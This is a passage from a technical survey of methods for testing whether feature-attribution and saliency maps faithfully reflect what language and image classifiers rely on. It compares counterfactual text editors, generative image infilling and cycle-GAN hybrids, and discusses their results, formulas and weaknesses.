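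In one example, a model reads a letter and predicts that a family will travel to a friend's home "by train". To change the prediction to "on foot", MiCE replaces "meet you at the train station" with "meet you at your home on foot".

Ross and colleagues meant these edits as explanations, but they also in effect tested the gradient attribution by hiding random words instead. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, both versions flipped every prediction, but the edits changed 17.3% of the words with gradients and 25.7% with random choice. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the version with gradients flipped 91.5% of predictions and the random version flipped 79.9%. Some of the gap may come from the editor, since MiCE also uses gradients to choose which words to hide while training it.

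Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice*, a general-purpose editor, by training GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences. Users can choose the type of edit, such as a negation, and where it goes. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes its edits without using the model under study, which only filters them afterwards. The survey treats this as a weakness in an explanation method. It is arguably an advantage for testing attributions, because an editor trained on one model's gradients may favour attributions based on gradients.

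The fourth ingredient is a way to explain why a model produced one output *rather than* another. A language model chooses its next word from tens of thousands, and a single attribution mixes the evidence for every aspect of that choice. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions tend to highlight the last word, "from", which explains little more than the "-ing" ending. A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when it compares "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when it compares "barking" with "walking".

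The calculation replaces the output for the target word, q(t), with its lead over the foil, q(t) − q(f). For erasure, the score of word i is

$$S_i = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where x¬ᵢ is the text with the embedding of word i set to zero. A word that raises both outputs equally gets a score of zero. Yin and Neubig checked these attributions on sentences where a rule of grammar determines which word ought to matter, such as the subject that makes a verb singular. Contrastive attributions generally ranked that word higher than ordinary ones did. That is mainly evidence of plausibility, since a model can choose the right verb form for the wrong reason.

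### How the test works

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) use two language models. The predictor, the model that the attributions explain, classifies a text by producing a label as its next word. The editor rewrites the text.

The editor is trained on ordinary labelled texts. For the phrase "a clear sense of purpose", labelled "positive", the training example contains the phrase with blanks in place of words such as "sense" and "purpose", then the label, then the complete phrase. The share of words blanked out varies at random between 5 and 50%. No training example pairs two texts with opposite labels, so the editor learns only which words tend to go with which label.

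The test then has four steps:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens of a text by how much they favour the predicted label over the foil, the label with the second-highest score.
2. Blanks replace the top 10% of tokens.
3. The editor fills the blanks, with the foil as its target label.
4. If the prediction flips, the test stops. If not, the share of blanks rises by 10 percentage points and the editor tries again, up to a limit of 50%.

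The score is the average share of blanks over many texts, with failures counted as 50%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that the attribution needing the fewest changes reflects the predictor's decision most faithfully.

The film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." has eight words and two punctuation marks. If each counts as one token, blanking out 10% of the review removes one token. Suppose an attribution ranks "superb" first. The editor receives the label "negative" and the review with "superb" blanked out, and fills the blank with "wooden". The prediction flips, so the attribution scores 10%.

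Suppose another attribution ranks "plot" first, followed by "but", "The" and "superb". With one blank, the editor might write "The pacing drags, but the acting is superb", and with two, "The pacing drags, and the acting is superb". Neither edit flips the prediction, and adding a third blank in place of "The" doesn't either. The editor can first replace "superb" at 40%, so that is the attribution's score. An attribution without "superb" in its top five will probably score 50%.

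Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, as predictors. They fine-tuned one on each dataset. The other was Google's public instruction-tuned version, which had no special training for these tasks. The editors were Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The tests covered 200 texts each from SST-2, IMDB and AG-News, whose articles fall into four topics.

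### How unfamiliar the altered texts are

To check whether the edits stayed in distribution, they measured how improbable each text was according to the predictor. They set a threshold that 99% of the original texts stayed below, and counted any altered text above it as out-of-distribution. They compared the editors with four kinds of removal. These are the percentages above the threshold for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, averaged over blanks of 10 to 50%. The columns show which attribution chose the words:

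| What happened to the chosen words | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rewritten by Pythia-2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Rewritten by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention blocked | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

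The gradient norm is the size of the gradient for each word's embedding. KernelSHAP, a common method, estimates SHAP values by fitting a linear model to masked copies of the text. Deleting words chosen using KernelSHAP pushed four times as many texts over the threshold as deleting words chosen using the gradient norm, so a deletion test on this model would compare the two attributions on unequally damaged texts. Blocking attention did badly here, although it was one of the mildest kinds of removal in Hase and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

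In the same comparison, no figure for the fine-tuned predictor exceeded 2.3%, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain this by citing evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes of style. The measurement may also be unreliable for this model. About 1% of the original texts lie above the threshold by definition, but only 0.0 to 0.5% did when mask tokens replaced up to half the words. If masking words makes a text look more normal than leaving it intact, the fine-tuned model's probabilities are probably a poor guide to what is familiar to it.

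The rankings of the attributions are better evidence. For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attributions by how many blanks they needed, and calculated the rank correlation between one replacement and another:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned: editor with editor | Fine-tuned: editor with removal | Instruction-tuned: editor with editor | Instruction-tuned: editor with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
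| SST-2 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.48–0.57 |
| IMDB | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.41–0.52 |
| AG-News | 0.81–0.86 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.31–0.53 |

For the fine-tuned model, the editors' rankings agreed with those from removal about as well as they agreed with one another. Someone testing attributions of such a model would get much the same ranking by deleting words, with far less work. The editors have an advantage only with the instruction-tuned model, where their rankings still agreed with one another but much less with those from removal. Different kinds of removal also gave different rankings for that model, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.67 on SST-2.

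Agreement between the three editors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learned the same task from the same data. Ties may also inflate the agreement. Most predictions on AG-News never flipped, so many attributions must have tied at 50%. If the calculation listed tied attributions in the same default order each time, it would count those ties as agreement. That could explain why the fine-tuned model's correlations are highest on AG-News, where the test worked worst.

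### Which attributions needed the fewest blanks

These are the average percentages of blanks with Pythia-1.4B as the editor (lower is better):

| Attribution | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
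| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

With the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm and leave-one-out clearly beat random choice on both sets of film reviews, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random. With the instruction-tuned model, the gaps were smaller. On AG-News, random choice beat every attribution method when either Pythia model was the editor, but KernelSHAP did best when GPT-J was the editor. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods work less well on models that haven't been trained for the specific task.

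The scores look closer together than the underlying results because failures count as 50%. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm flipped 67.5% of predictions and random choice flipped only 22.5%. Without the failures, both methods needed about 26% blanks on average. The difference between their scores, 33.5 for the gradient norm and 44.6 for random choice, therefore comes almost entirely from how often the prediction flipped, although the texts that random choice could flip were probably easier.

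The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. On IMDB, with GPT-J and the instruction-tuned model, random choice flipped more predictions than the gradient norm (55.5% against 44.0%) but needed more blanks on average (45.8% against 44.0%).

### Poor attributions or a blunt test

On AG-News, the test itself seems too insensitive to distinguish attributions from random choice. Even with the fine-tuned model, rewriting the words chosen by an attribution never flipped more than 24.5% of predictions, compared with 15.5 to 18.5% for randomly chosen words. With 200 texts, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance. A sports article probably contains names and terms that identify its topic throughout, so the editor may be unable to turn it into a business article by rewriting half the words, even if the attribution chooses them well.

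Some of the AG-News figures are also hard to reconcile. With GPT-J and the instruction-tuned model, choosing words at random flipped 17% of predictions. If the other 83% are each counted as 50% blanks, the average share of blanks must be at least 43%, but the reported figure is 39.2%.

A stronger editor would probably flip more predictions. MiCE flipped every prediction on IMDB even with random masking, while Pythia-1.4B with random blanks flipped 33.5% of the fine-tuned model's predictions. The studies used different predictors, which may explain part of the gap, but MiCE also samples many versions and keeps the most promising. A stronger editor would not necessarily make a better test, because if it can flip any prediction from any set of blanks, only the size of the edit can distinguish attributions. On IMDB, MiCE's edit sizes still differed between words chosen by gradients and words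 chosen at random, but its searches are slow, at about 15 seconds per review.

The editor's skill can't explain the results for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP on film reviews, since the same editor flipped three times as many of the fine-tuned model's SST-2 predictions with the gradient norm. The way Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated integrated gradients might. They approximated the integral with only five steps. For the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where the correct attribution at x = 1 is 0.993, their five-step formula gives

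$$\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} 5e^{-k} = 0.578$$

An error that large could easily change a ranking if it affected some words more than others. The poor result may therefore reflect this low-compute version more than integrated gradients in general.

The test may also favour attributions that measure sensitivity, as Robustness-S does. Plain gradients did well on both tests, while integrated gradients and SHAP did badly. But leave-one-out, which measures the effect of losing a word, did almost as well as the gradient norm here, so this can only be part of the explanation.

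The instruction-tuned model's predictions don't seem to be harder for these editors to flip, even though the editors learned from the same datasets as the fine-tuned predictor. With random blanks on SST-2, Pythia-1.4B flipped 22.5% of the fine-tuned model's predictions and 21.0% of the instruction-tuned model's. With blanks chosen by the gradient norm, it flipped 67.5% and 34.5%, so the attributions lost most of their advantage over random blanks on the instruction-tuned model. This supports Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's conclusion, at least for short reviews, though the instruction-tuned model may also spread its reliance over more words, in which case even blanks chosen by a perfect attribution would flip fewer predictions.

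A more basic problem is that the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. In Kim and colleagues' example, replacing a comma with "not" lowered the output from 0.979 to 0.457, which is enough to flip the prediction. BERT rarely suggests "not" there, but it is an obvious choice for an editor whose target is "negative". An attribution that ranked the comma first could then get a perfect score, although the comma contributed almost nothing. In Li and Janson's terms, the test uses spoofing on purpose. It measures how much an editor can change the prediction by rewriting a position, which is related to the importance of the word there but distinct from it. Comparing attributions with random blanks helps because random choice will sometimes hit such positions too, but it doesn't correct for an attribution that picks them systematically.

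Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh check realism only in terms of fluency. "The plot drags, but the acting is wooden" would probably pass, although the "but" no longer makes sense. They also acknowledge that the editor may pick up the predictor's shortcuts. If reviews that mention a certain director are usually negative in the training data, an editor could flip the prediction by replacing a word with the director's name. The edited review would be fluent, and it would show that the predictor responds to the name, but not that the replaced word had mattered.

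One way to make the test less blunt is to stop requiring a flip. Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024), in *SCENE*, argue that changing a few words in a long, enthusiastic review is unlikely to reverse its classification. They hide the top-ranked words, let BERT fill the gaps K times, and average the drop in the probability of the original class:

$$f(x) - \frac{f(x'_1) + \dots + f(x'_K)}{K}$$

Here f is the output for the original class, and x′₁ to x′_K are the rewritten versions of the text x. An attribution's final score is the average over all the texts. Suppose BERT replaces "superb" with "great", "good" and "wooden", and the output falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.30 respectively. The three new outputs average 0.66, so the score for this text is 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24, even though only one version flips the prediction. A second score divides the drop by how much the text's meaning changes, so small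 edits with large effects score highest.

This records partial effects that a flip rate would miss. But BERT chooses replacements without being given a target class, so a low score may only mean that it kept using near-synonyms.

### Tests on larger language models

Two later studies of larger models still test attributions by removal. Both explain generated text, which has no short list of labels to choose a foil from. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and left other tasks to future work.

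Walker and Ewetz (2025) cite the editor test in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, but they evaluate their own method, CAGE, differently. CAGE traces a prompt's influence on an answer through the reasoning that the model writes in between. To test it on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. In all 40 comparisons on a set of maths problems, CAGE did better than attributions that ignore the intermediate steps.

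Rows of end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a prompt are probably as unfamiliar to these models as unknown-word tokens were to Gemma. One of the attribution methods that Walker and Ewetz compared, with and without CAGE, also computes its scores by replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. Another, ReAGent, takes its replacements from a language model to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, but the test still scores it on such inputs.

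Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, delete whole sentences without replacing them. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write a biography from a list of facts, then ran each model again, once with only the selected facts and once without them. A separate model judged whether each new biography still implied a chosen sentence from the original. The score is the rate at which it did with only the selected facts minus the rate without them, so higher is better. For Llama, their own method had rates of 0.620 and 0.512, a score of 0.108. Random selection scored −0.244.

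A list with a few facts missing is still an ordinary list, so the out-of-distribution objection is much weaker here than for single words. The choice of success measure matters more. On the judged version of the comparison, matching words between the facts and the sentence scored only 0.060, below the 0.108 for Rezaee and colleagues' method. When the comparison used the probability of the original sentence instead, word matching had a gap of 0.725, against 0.124 for their method.

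## Replacing image regions with generated content

An image-generating model can fill in a missing region of a photograph, much as a language model fills in a blank in a sentence. Researchers have used such models more often to compute attributions for images, which they usually call saliency maps, than to test them.

### Filling a gap from its surroundings

Covering a duck's head with a grey square produces an image unlike the ordinary photographs a classifier was trained on. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) therefore replace the region with content that fits the rest of the picture and measure how the output changes. They sample replacements from a generative model and average the classifier's outputs, much as Kim and colleagues later did for words with BERT.

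Their attribution method, FIDO, searches for the region that matters most. Let z be a mask with a 1 for each pixel that stays and a 0 for each pixel that the generator replaces. Let φ(x, z) be the filled-in image, and s the log-odds of class c. The search minimises one of two objectives:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \cdot \text{pixels replaced}\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[-s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \cdot \text{pixels kept}\big]$$

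The first objective finds a small region whose replacement lowers the score of the class. The second finds a small region that keeps the score high when the generator replaces everything else. The two size penalties are swapped in the paper. As printed, they would make it optimal to replace the whole image in the first case and to keep all of it in the second. Trying every mask is impossible, so FIDO learns a probability for each pixel, and these probabilities are the attribution. Processing one image takes about a minute.

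The first objective produced more artefacts. Chang and colleagues suspect that it is too easy to satisfy, because an edit can lower the score of class c by raising the score of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes, as adversarial perturbations do. They used the second objective for their main experiments.

They compared six fillings on two measures. The localization error is the share of images for which a box around the highlighted pixels doesn't match a box drawn by people. For the Saliency Metric, they crop the image to the box around the highlighted pixels, enlarge the crop and classify it. The metric is the log of the box's share of the image minus the log of the probability of the class, so a small box that the classifier still recognises gets a low score. Lower is better on both:

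| Filling used by FIDO | Saliency Metric | Localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| VAE (a generative network) | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN (a stronger generative network) | −0.021 | 57.0% |

CA-GAN is the best filling on one measure and the worst on the other. Chang and colleagues give more weight to the Saliency Metric because a classifier may need only part of an object, or may use its surroundings. For example, FIDO highlights the net around a fish in one photograph. Their reasoning is a fair basis for giving the boxes less weight, since the boxes test plausibility.

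Chang et al. also ran a deletion test on 1,533 photographs, using CA-GAN to fill in the removed pixels. FIDO with CA-GAN needed to remove the fewest pixels to lower the score. They acknowledge that this version may be better adapted to a test that uses the same generator, but FIDO with the other two context-based fillings also beat the blurred and random versions.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, measured how much infilling adds to a related method, in which a small network learns to output a mask for any image. They added different infillers to an otherwise similar setup. These are the results for a fixed classifier. The last column measures how well the mask matches human outlines of objects, and higher is better there:

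| Filling | Localization error | Saliency Metric | Match with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 0.04 | 58.11 |
| Blur | 36.2% | 0.08 | 58.92 |
| CA-GAN | 39.4% | 0.11 | 52.60 |
| DFNet (another generative network) | 39.6% | −0.03 | 55.37 |

Both generative infillers made localization worse, and only DFNet improved the Saliency Metric. CA-GAN may have done badly because its public version was trained only on rectangular holes, whereas these masks are irregular. When Phang and colleagues kept training the classifiers on masked images, infilling still gave no major improvement in localization. They suggest that classifiers trained this way have less need of an infiller.

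The gain for DFNet is hard to interpret because the Saliency Metric itself looks unreliable. In the same comparison, a mask that kept the central half of every image, regardless of content, scored −0.09. That beats every row of the table, even though the mask doesn't use the classifier.

### When the filling restores the evidence

Chang and colleagues tested their methods of filling in hidden pixels by hiding random pixels in 1,000 photographs, filling them in, and measuring the classifier's probability for the original class. The probability stayed highest when the two generative networks did the filling. The researchers treat a higher probability as a sign of better filling, since hiding random pixels shouldn't remove the object.

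An infiller's ability to reconstruct hidden content from its surroundings can be a problem in a removal test. Suppose a classifier recognises geese entirely by their beaks, and the test hides the beak. The infiller generates a new beak based on the rest of the goose, so the classifier's output barely changes and the beak seems unimportant.

The extreme case is a model with output f = x₁ and two input features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. An infiller that has learned the data will predict x₁ perfectly from x₂, so replacing x₁ doesn't change the output, and its measured importance is zero. Replacing x₂ doesn't change the output either, because f doesn't depend on it. The test therefore can't show which feature the model uses.

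Averaging over fillings still correctly measures how much information a region gives the classifier beyond what the rest of the image implies. This differs from how heavily the model relies on the region, especially when the infiller is good and the image is repetitive. A weak infiller has the opposite problem because it leaves an unfamiliar patch. Chang and colleagues note only this second limit, that the generator's quality limits the quality of the attributions.

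### Copying real pixels into a counterfactual

A generator that aims for a different class can't simply put the evidence back. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, build a test on this idea, with five steps:

1. For a pair of classes i and j, train a cycle-GAN. This consists of two generators, one that turns images of class i into class j and one that does the reverse. During training, other networks try to tell the results from real images, and each round trip has to return roughly the image it started from.
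2. Translate a real image x_R of class i into a counterfactual x_C. Keep the pair only if the classifier gives x_C a probability of at least 0.8 for class j.
3. Compute an attribution and select the pixels above some threshold. This gives a mask m, with a 1 for each selected pixel.
4. Copy the selected pixels from the real image into the counterfactual, which produces a hybrid, x_H = m·x_R + (1 − m)·x_C.
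5. Lower the threshold in steps, so that the mask grows, and record how far the probability of class i recovers.

The DAC score (named after the paper's title) is the area under the resulting curve. If a is the share of pixels copied and fᵢ is the classifier's probability for class i, then

$$\text{DAC} = \int_0^1 \big[f_i(x_H(a)) - f_i(x_C)\big]\, da$$

For example, suppose the classifier gives the counterfactual a probability of 0.03 for class i. Copying the top 10% of pixels raises this to 0.80, copying 50% raises it to 0.96, and copying all of them raises it to 0.98. If these points are joined with straight lines, the area under the lines and above the starting probability of 0.03 is 0.85. For an attribution that reaches only 0.08 at 10% and 0.48 at 50%, the area is 0.45.

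The procedure resembles the insertion curve of Petsiuk and colleagues, but it starts from a realistic image of another class instead of a blurred canvas. It also tests sufficiency, while pasting counterfactual pixels into the real image would test necessity.

Eckstein and colleagues tested five attribution methods, each in two versions. The standard version uses only the real image. The other version also uses the counterfactual, as its baseline, so integrated gradients, for example, integrates gradients along the straight line between the two images.

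The four datasets were MNIST, Synapses, Disc-A and Disc-B. Synapses consists of electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, each labelled with one of six neurotransmitters. A network can identify the neurotransmitter from the image, but human experts can't. Disc-A and Disc-B are artificial. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is even or odd. In Disc-B, each image contains two of three kinds of shape (triangles, squares and discs), and the class is the missing kind.

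Each cell below gives the DAC score (higher is better) of the standard version, then the score with the counterfactual as the baseline. Deep Lift compares the network's activations for the input with those for the baseline. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions using a late layer of the network, and guided Grad-CAM sharpens Grad-CAM's map.

| Attribution | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
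| Integrated gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| Deep Lift | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Gradient × input | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
| Difference between the two images | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
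| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

### What raises the score

The counterfactual version does better in all twenty comparisons, but it has an unfair advantage. Where the real image and the counterfactual are identical, copying a pixel from one to the other can't affect the result, and integrated gradients with this baseline gives that pixel a score of exactly zero. The standard version doesn't use any information about which pixels the generator changed.

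The row for the difference between the two images shows how much this knowledge helps. This method ranks pixels by how much the generator changed them and ignores the classifier, yet it ties for first place on MNIST and matches integrated gradients on both artificial datasets. The best attributions clearly beat it only on Synapses, where Deep Lift scores 0.79 and integrated gradients 0.75, against 0.63 for the difference. Those margins are the study's best evidence that the classifier's gradients add information. Eckstein and colleagues note that on harder data, a large difference in brightness is often unimportant to the classifier.

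Disc-A is especially unfair to the standard versions. If an image has three triangles, erasing any one of them makes the number even, and the generator erases only one. An attribution that spreads its scores over all three describes the classifier reasonably well but loses points for the two that the generator did not erase. The function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) raised the same difficulty. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a standard attribution should highlight here. Its low score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about its faithfulness.

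Comparing only the standard versions of the methods avoids unequal access to the counterfactual, but their ranking changes between datasets. Grad-CAM does worse than random on Synapses and Disc-A but is the best standard method on Disc-B, where integrated gradients matches random.

A hybrid of the real image and the counterfactual can have visible seams or contain an impossible object, such as half of one digit joined to half of another, even if both source images look normal. Eckstein and colleagues close small holes in the mask and blur its edges with a standard deviation of 11 pixels. On an image 128 pixels wide, this blur also brings in real content from around the selected pixels, so an attribution's score may partly depend on pixels it did not select. Eckstein and colleagues did not measure how much the hybrids differ from the classifier's training images. Scattered pixels probably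 make stranger hybrids than compact regions do. If so, part of an attribution map's score reflects the map's shape, as Song and colleagues found for retraining.

Dropping the failed translations may also bias the sample. The remaining images are those the generator could convincingly translate to the other class, and the classifier may use different features for the dropped images. Eckstein and colleagues warn that failures can make up a large fraction of the data, and that GANs tend to reproduce only some of the variety in their training images.

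Training cycle-GANs takes too much computing time for large classification tasks. Each of the study's 64 cycle-GANs took about five days on one graphics processor. ImageNet's thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so training a cycle-GAN for each would take about 2.5 million processor-days. Many pairs would also fail because the classes have to look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that a cycle-GAN could usefully turn a mouse into a tree.

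The procedure has been more useful for biology than for ranking attributions. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* applies it to synapses, using 15 cycle-GANs for the six neurotransmitters. For each pair of images, the researchers found the smallest mask that flips the classification, then sorted the pairs by mask size and looked for visible differences. Funke Lab, which developed the method, later tested its successor, QuAC, on artificial images of protein clumps in cells, where the true differences between the classes are known.

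### Changing the scene itself

Editing a picture directly creates seams. When a program draws the picture, a researcher can avoid them by changing the underlying scene and redrawing it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this with ToyBox, a version of Atari games whose internal state can be edited, to check what people infer from the saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

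In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and people often infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed at about the same strength, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

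This result counts against the tunnel explanation more than against the saliency map. The agent may respond to a tunnel on only one side, in which case a faithful map would change this way.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing an attribution. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse to differing degrees, which supports the maps, since the agent does use the score. But the highlight on the score stayed nearly the same in every condition. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27, so the maps identified a feature that mattered without indicating how much each change would matter.

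The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. During ordinary play, one of the five enemies had somewhat higher saliency when it was nearer (a correlation of −0.275 with distance). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation for that enemy shrank to −0.028, and the correlations for the other four were also close to zero.

Redrawing the scene guarantees a coherent picture, but it may still be unfamiliar to the agent. During training, the score never starts at 3,000 and falls, so the worse play may partly be a reaction to a strange input. Changing the state can also alter more than the researcher intended. For example, moving the player changes its distance from every enemy. Few image classifiers come with a program that can redraw their inputs.

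### Diffusion models and image editors

For ordinary photographs, the nearest substitute is an image editor that follows a text prompt. Few studies have used one to score attribution maps. The main example is *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025), which uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Its test is close to the one Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed for text, and it uses the classifier's second-ranked class as the foil.

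The researcher blanks out the 10% of the image that an attribution ranks highest, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and Stable Diffusion fills the gaps, using the foil's name as the prompt. The result counts in the attribution's favor only if the classifier then predicts the foil. The researcher repeats this in steps up to 50%, because beyond that the generator often just adds a second object. Requiring the prediction to change to the foil excludes changes to unrelated classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", which often followed deletion or blurring.

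The foil also has to be something Stable Diffusion can generate. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for each ImageNet class and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. For ResNet-50, this left 661 of the 1,000 classes.

A flip doesn't count as a full point. Cohen and colleagues multiply it by a weight:

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

M is the set of filled-in pixels. T is the set of pixels that the attribution method ranks highest for the foil in the original image, and T′ is the corresponding set for the edited image. The weight is meant to confirm that the new content caused the flip, but it relies on the attribution method being tested. An attribution that marked the centre of every image would make T, T′ and M identical and always get the full weight of 1. If the random baseline draws a new map each time, a pixel in T′ has only a 1 − 0.9² =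 19% chance of lying in T or M at the 10% step. Each random flip would then count for about 0.19, even if random patches flipped the prediction as often as the best attribution.

That matters because the main evidence for the test is how well it separates attributions from random maps. On a scale where the attributions' scores run from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two was 0.49 to 0.69 on three convolutional networks, compared with 0.07 to 0.43 when regions were deleted, blurred or filled with the average colour. On a vision transformer, blurring gave a slightly larger gap (0.59 against 0.57). Cohen and colleagues report that the attribution methods also cluster more closely when the weight is left out.

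On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranks first in all three older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranks first in the new one, and there is no ground truth to show which ranking is correct. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels benefit from out-of-distribution effects in the older tests. But they work with patches because Stable Diffusion handles scattered pixels badly, so their own test may favour compact maps.

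Cohen and colleagues also showed 22 people pairs of maps on which their test and an older one disagreed. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test ranked first. The researchers count this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but people can judge only plausibility from a map and a photograph.

In some tasks, a generator can't make neutral edits. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rules out diffusion models for testing classifiers that detect AI-generated images, because the filling adds the trace that the classifier relies on. Other classifiers may also react to such traces, in ways that are harder to notice.

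Removal remains common. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) evaluates its new attribution method by replacing pixels with the average colour and with the neighbour-based filling of Rong and colleagues. Poolpol and colleagues note that even blocking attention, which needs no generator, is still uncommon in medical imaging.

Instruction-based editors have so far been used more to test written explanations. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), a vision-language model answers a question about an image and explains its answer. A language model picks out a visual detail that the explanation cites, an editor changes that detail, and the vision-language model answers and explains again. A language model then judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image. The follow-up, *Uncovering Faithfulness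 Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), includes an example in which a model cites the strings of a racket. After the editor replaces them with a solid surface, the model gives the same answer and still mentions strings.

In the newer version, the model's answer doesn't have to change after every edit. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen may still call it a car when the headlights are removed, provided that it stops citing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six models tested on 300 image–question pairs, responded consistently to 60% of the edits. The other models responded consistently to between 44% and 57%. Failing the test is evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, but passing shows only that this edit exposed no inconsistency.

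The 2026 study also checks where the editor made its changes, which a test of attribution maps would need to do as well. An edit passes if it alters more than 10% of the pixels inside the target area and less than 30% of those outside. The second limit is loose, because if the target covers a tenth of the image, a passing edit could change pixels outside it that make up almost 27% of the whole image, more than twice the target's own area. This may be tolerable for a written explanation, and two human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 90% and 95% of edits. But it would be a serious flaw in a test of attribution maps, which has to attribute any flip in the prediction to the selected pixels.

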